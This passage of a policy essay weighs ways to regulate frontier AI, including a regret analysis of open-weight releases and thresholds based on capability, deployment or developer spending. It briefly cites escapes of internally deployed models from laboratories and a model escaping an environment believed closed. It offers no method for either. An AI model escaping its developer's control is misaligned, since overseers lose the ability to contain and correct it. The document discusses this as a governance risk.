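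The warning about inconsistency does apply to the reasoning behind a particular rule. Suppose a legislature exempts models that a company uses only internally, on the grounds that harm arises when customers get access, but relies on the same law to stop models from escaping the laboratory. The reasoning behind the exemption ignores the risk that a model could escape while it is still used only internally.

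Contradictory rules are harder to reconcile, since a company cannot both publish a model's parameters and keep them secret. But many rules that seem contradictory are compatible because they cover different things. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), the blogger danielms wants to stop frontier development but sees no need to ban open-weight models, because current ones are too weak to improve themselves and smaller laboratories lack the computing power to get them to do so. danielms works for a company that serves such models, and the argument will weaken as the models improve. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the case for concentration differs between layers of the industry. A government could therefore keep tight control of chips while encouraging thousands of companies to compete in applications.

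Hedging doesn't ease the competition for money and attention, and may worsen it, because two sets of policies cost more than one. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access to models diverts resources from repairing the systems that attackers would target. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps defend American infrastructure against cyberattacks. The proposal shows that the government neglected defence while restricting models, but not that the restrictions caused the neglect. The EU began enforcing its rules for the largest models with a unit of 36 people, so overseeing a few developers need not use up a cybersecurity budget.

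Political attention is limited too, as Leicht argues. A legislature could put both policies into one statute and have the restrictions lapse if it failed to fund the defences. This would keep it from forgetting hospitals, but the statute would be harder to pass than either policy alone.

### Should a company be allowed to publish a powerful model?

Suppose an American company wants to publish the parameters of a model about as capable as the best closed ones. The government can allow this or refuse. It can reverse a refusal later, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) emphasises that the developer loses control of the model after publication. The table gives each result an invented score, where higher is better.

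| Policy | AI remains a normal technology | AI proves very hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Allow release | +20 | −100 |
| Refuse release | 0 | −40 |

Releasing the model brings cheaper access, more competition and better tools for defenders if AI remains a normal technology, but it makes a disaster worse or more likely if AI proves hard to control. Refusing to release it still scores −40 in the second case because other models and the company's own copy remain dangerous.

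Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI catastrophe. A government that agrees with them can compare regrets instead, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. Allowing the release causes no regret if AI remains normal and a regret of 60 if it doesn't. Refusing it causes a regret of 20 if AI remains normal and none if it doesn't. The comparison favours refusal because its worst-case regret is smaller.

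If a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model a few months later, an American refusal to allow release would prevent much less harm. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber ability by only four to seven months. If the score for refusal in the bad future falls from −40 to −90, the worst-case regret of allowing release drops to 10, which is now lower than that of refusing.

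It can change back, because the foreign model may also supply most of the benefits. If that raises the score for refusal in the normal future from 0 to 12, the regret from refusing is only 8.

| Assumption | Worst-case regret of allowing | Worst-case regret of refusing | Smaller regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else publishes an equivalent | 60 | 20 | Refuse |
| A foreign equivalent brings the danger but few of the benefits | 10 | 20 | Allow |
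| A foreign equivalent brings most of both | 10 | 8 | Refuse |

Much therefore depends on which benefits a Chinese model could not replace. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American open models would increase competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Hedlin fears that without them the United States will cede the global market for open models to China. Both points make the second row seem more realistic than the third, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in the answer.

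Comparing regrets still relies implicitly on probabilities. With two policies and two futures, it always gives the same answer as assuming that each future is equally likely. On the original scores, someone who thinks the bad future has less than a 25 per cent chance should allow the release, because the expected regrets are equal at 25 per cent (0.25 × 60 = 0.75 × 20). The method also fails if the bad future includes extinction, because with a score of −1,000,000 instead of −100, a government would refuse almost anything that might conceivably contribute to it.

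Delaying the release could be better than either policy. Suppose the company waits six months for tests and loses 4 points by waiting. If the tests reliably show whether the model is dangerous, the worst-case regret is only 4. If they miss the danger, the government allows the release and the regret is 64, including the 4 points lost to the delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on risk assessments and demonstrated safety. These tiers would also limit regret if the assessments were reliable, but could allow a dangerous release if they were not.

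### Drawing the line at a capability

A government could treat most models as products and reserve stricter rules for those with dangerous abilities. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, seems to draw a similar line in *Our position on open-weights models*, where he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models.

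A rule triggered by a model's abilities would require officials to measure them, for example by testing whether the model can find software vulnerabilities. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that such a rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one could bring them under the law. They add that abilities are hardest to determine during training, when some of the most worrying ones may emerge.

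Training compute is easier to measure but can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its training resources while progress came from ever larger initial training runs, but Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that this period is ending.

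Lawmakers can also let the line move. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission amend its thresholds, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. A moving line suits concerns about loss of control, since that danger is probably greatest in the most advanced models. It works badly against misuse, because a model that can help a terrorist build a weapon is just as dangerous after a better model comes out.

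### Drawing the line at deployment

Another design would put laboratories under strict oversight while they develop a model and leave the applications that are sold to ordinary product law. Each framing would apply to the stage it fits best. Regulators would have to decide when development ends, which is getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how the law should treat a model that keeps learning after its release, or one that a developer never sells but uses to make money on financial markets.

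The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites this year's escapes of internally deployed models as evidence that the risks of frontier AI are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. The AI Act covers these cases poorly because it mostly applies once a model is on the market. It might be better for regulation to begin when a model gains access to live networks, money or the code of its successor, since it can then affect things outside the test. But the developer controls the records of that access, so regulators would need inspectors inside the laboratory. This approach would also fail if a model escaped from an environment that everyone believed was closed.

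### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid drawing either line by regulating the company. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Other laws would still govern applications built by anyone else.

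They compare AI developers with banks. What a drugmaker does after selling a drug rarely makes that drug more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Frontier AI resembles banking because a developer can create danger without releasing a new model. It might fail to protect a secret training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens can consult a weaker model that has that knowledge.

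A law aimed at companies also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. A developer could disclose at regular intervals any dangerous behaviour it had found in any system it was training, storing or using, instead of filing a report with each release. Penalties could still make a company reluctant to look for such behaviour, but not knowing about it would no longer exempt the company from the law.

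The main measurement is spending, which accountants already know how to check. A company might split itself up to stay below the limit, but banking and labour law have ways of treating related firms as one. A sham would also be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. SB 53 sets a compute threshold for all its duties and adds a revenue threshold for the heavier ones. For someone who fears a successor, spending is a better trigger than revenue, because a laboratory could spend billions on superintelligence before it sold anything.

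This design fails when dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending limit may miss models well behind the frontier that could still help someone make a biological weapon, and that they have no very good answer to this. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. A government can pursue both policies, monitoring the few companies where a new danger would probably appear first and preparing everyone else for abilities that have already spread.

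Under a proposal published by Lawfare, frontier developers would regulate themselves through a body whose rules would have the force of law. Appeals would go to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The executive branch is considering the idea. Critics expect that such a body would either be captured by the industry or stifle it.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

A government could also treat AI as a normal technology for now and decide in advance what evidence would trigger stricter rules. This approach follows most directly from the agreement in the *Asterisk* essay. Scores on existing tests wouldn't be useful evidence, because both camps expect them to keep rising whichever camp is right. A better measure would be how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, or whether it can replace the people who do it.

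Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They regard such abilities as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects, so the two camps could agree that a threshold had been crossed and still disagree about whether that justified a restriction. They would have to settle that disagreement when they wrote the law.

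Government interventions without an agreed trigger have gone poorly. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model without specific legal authority or concrete thresholds. After the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on two later models, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". Another Lawfare article warns that a government that hasn't prepared for the next jump in ability may have to choose between a crackdown and simply accepting the model.

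Companies have set their own triggers, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the last two years. A legal trigger would be harder to abandon, but much of the evidence would still come from the developers, and it could arrive too late to act on.

A trigger can also go off by mistake, so the law would have to limit what follows. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. A statute could set such limits by listing the permitted restrictions and ending them after six months unless Congress renewed them on fresh evidence. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but someone who fears a superintelligence would have to trust Congress to renew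 the restrictions in time.
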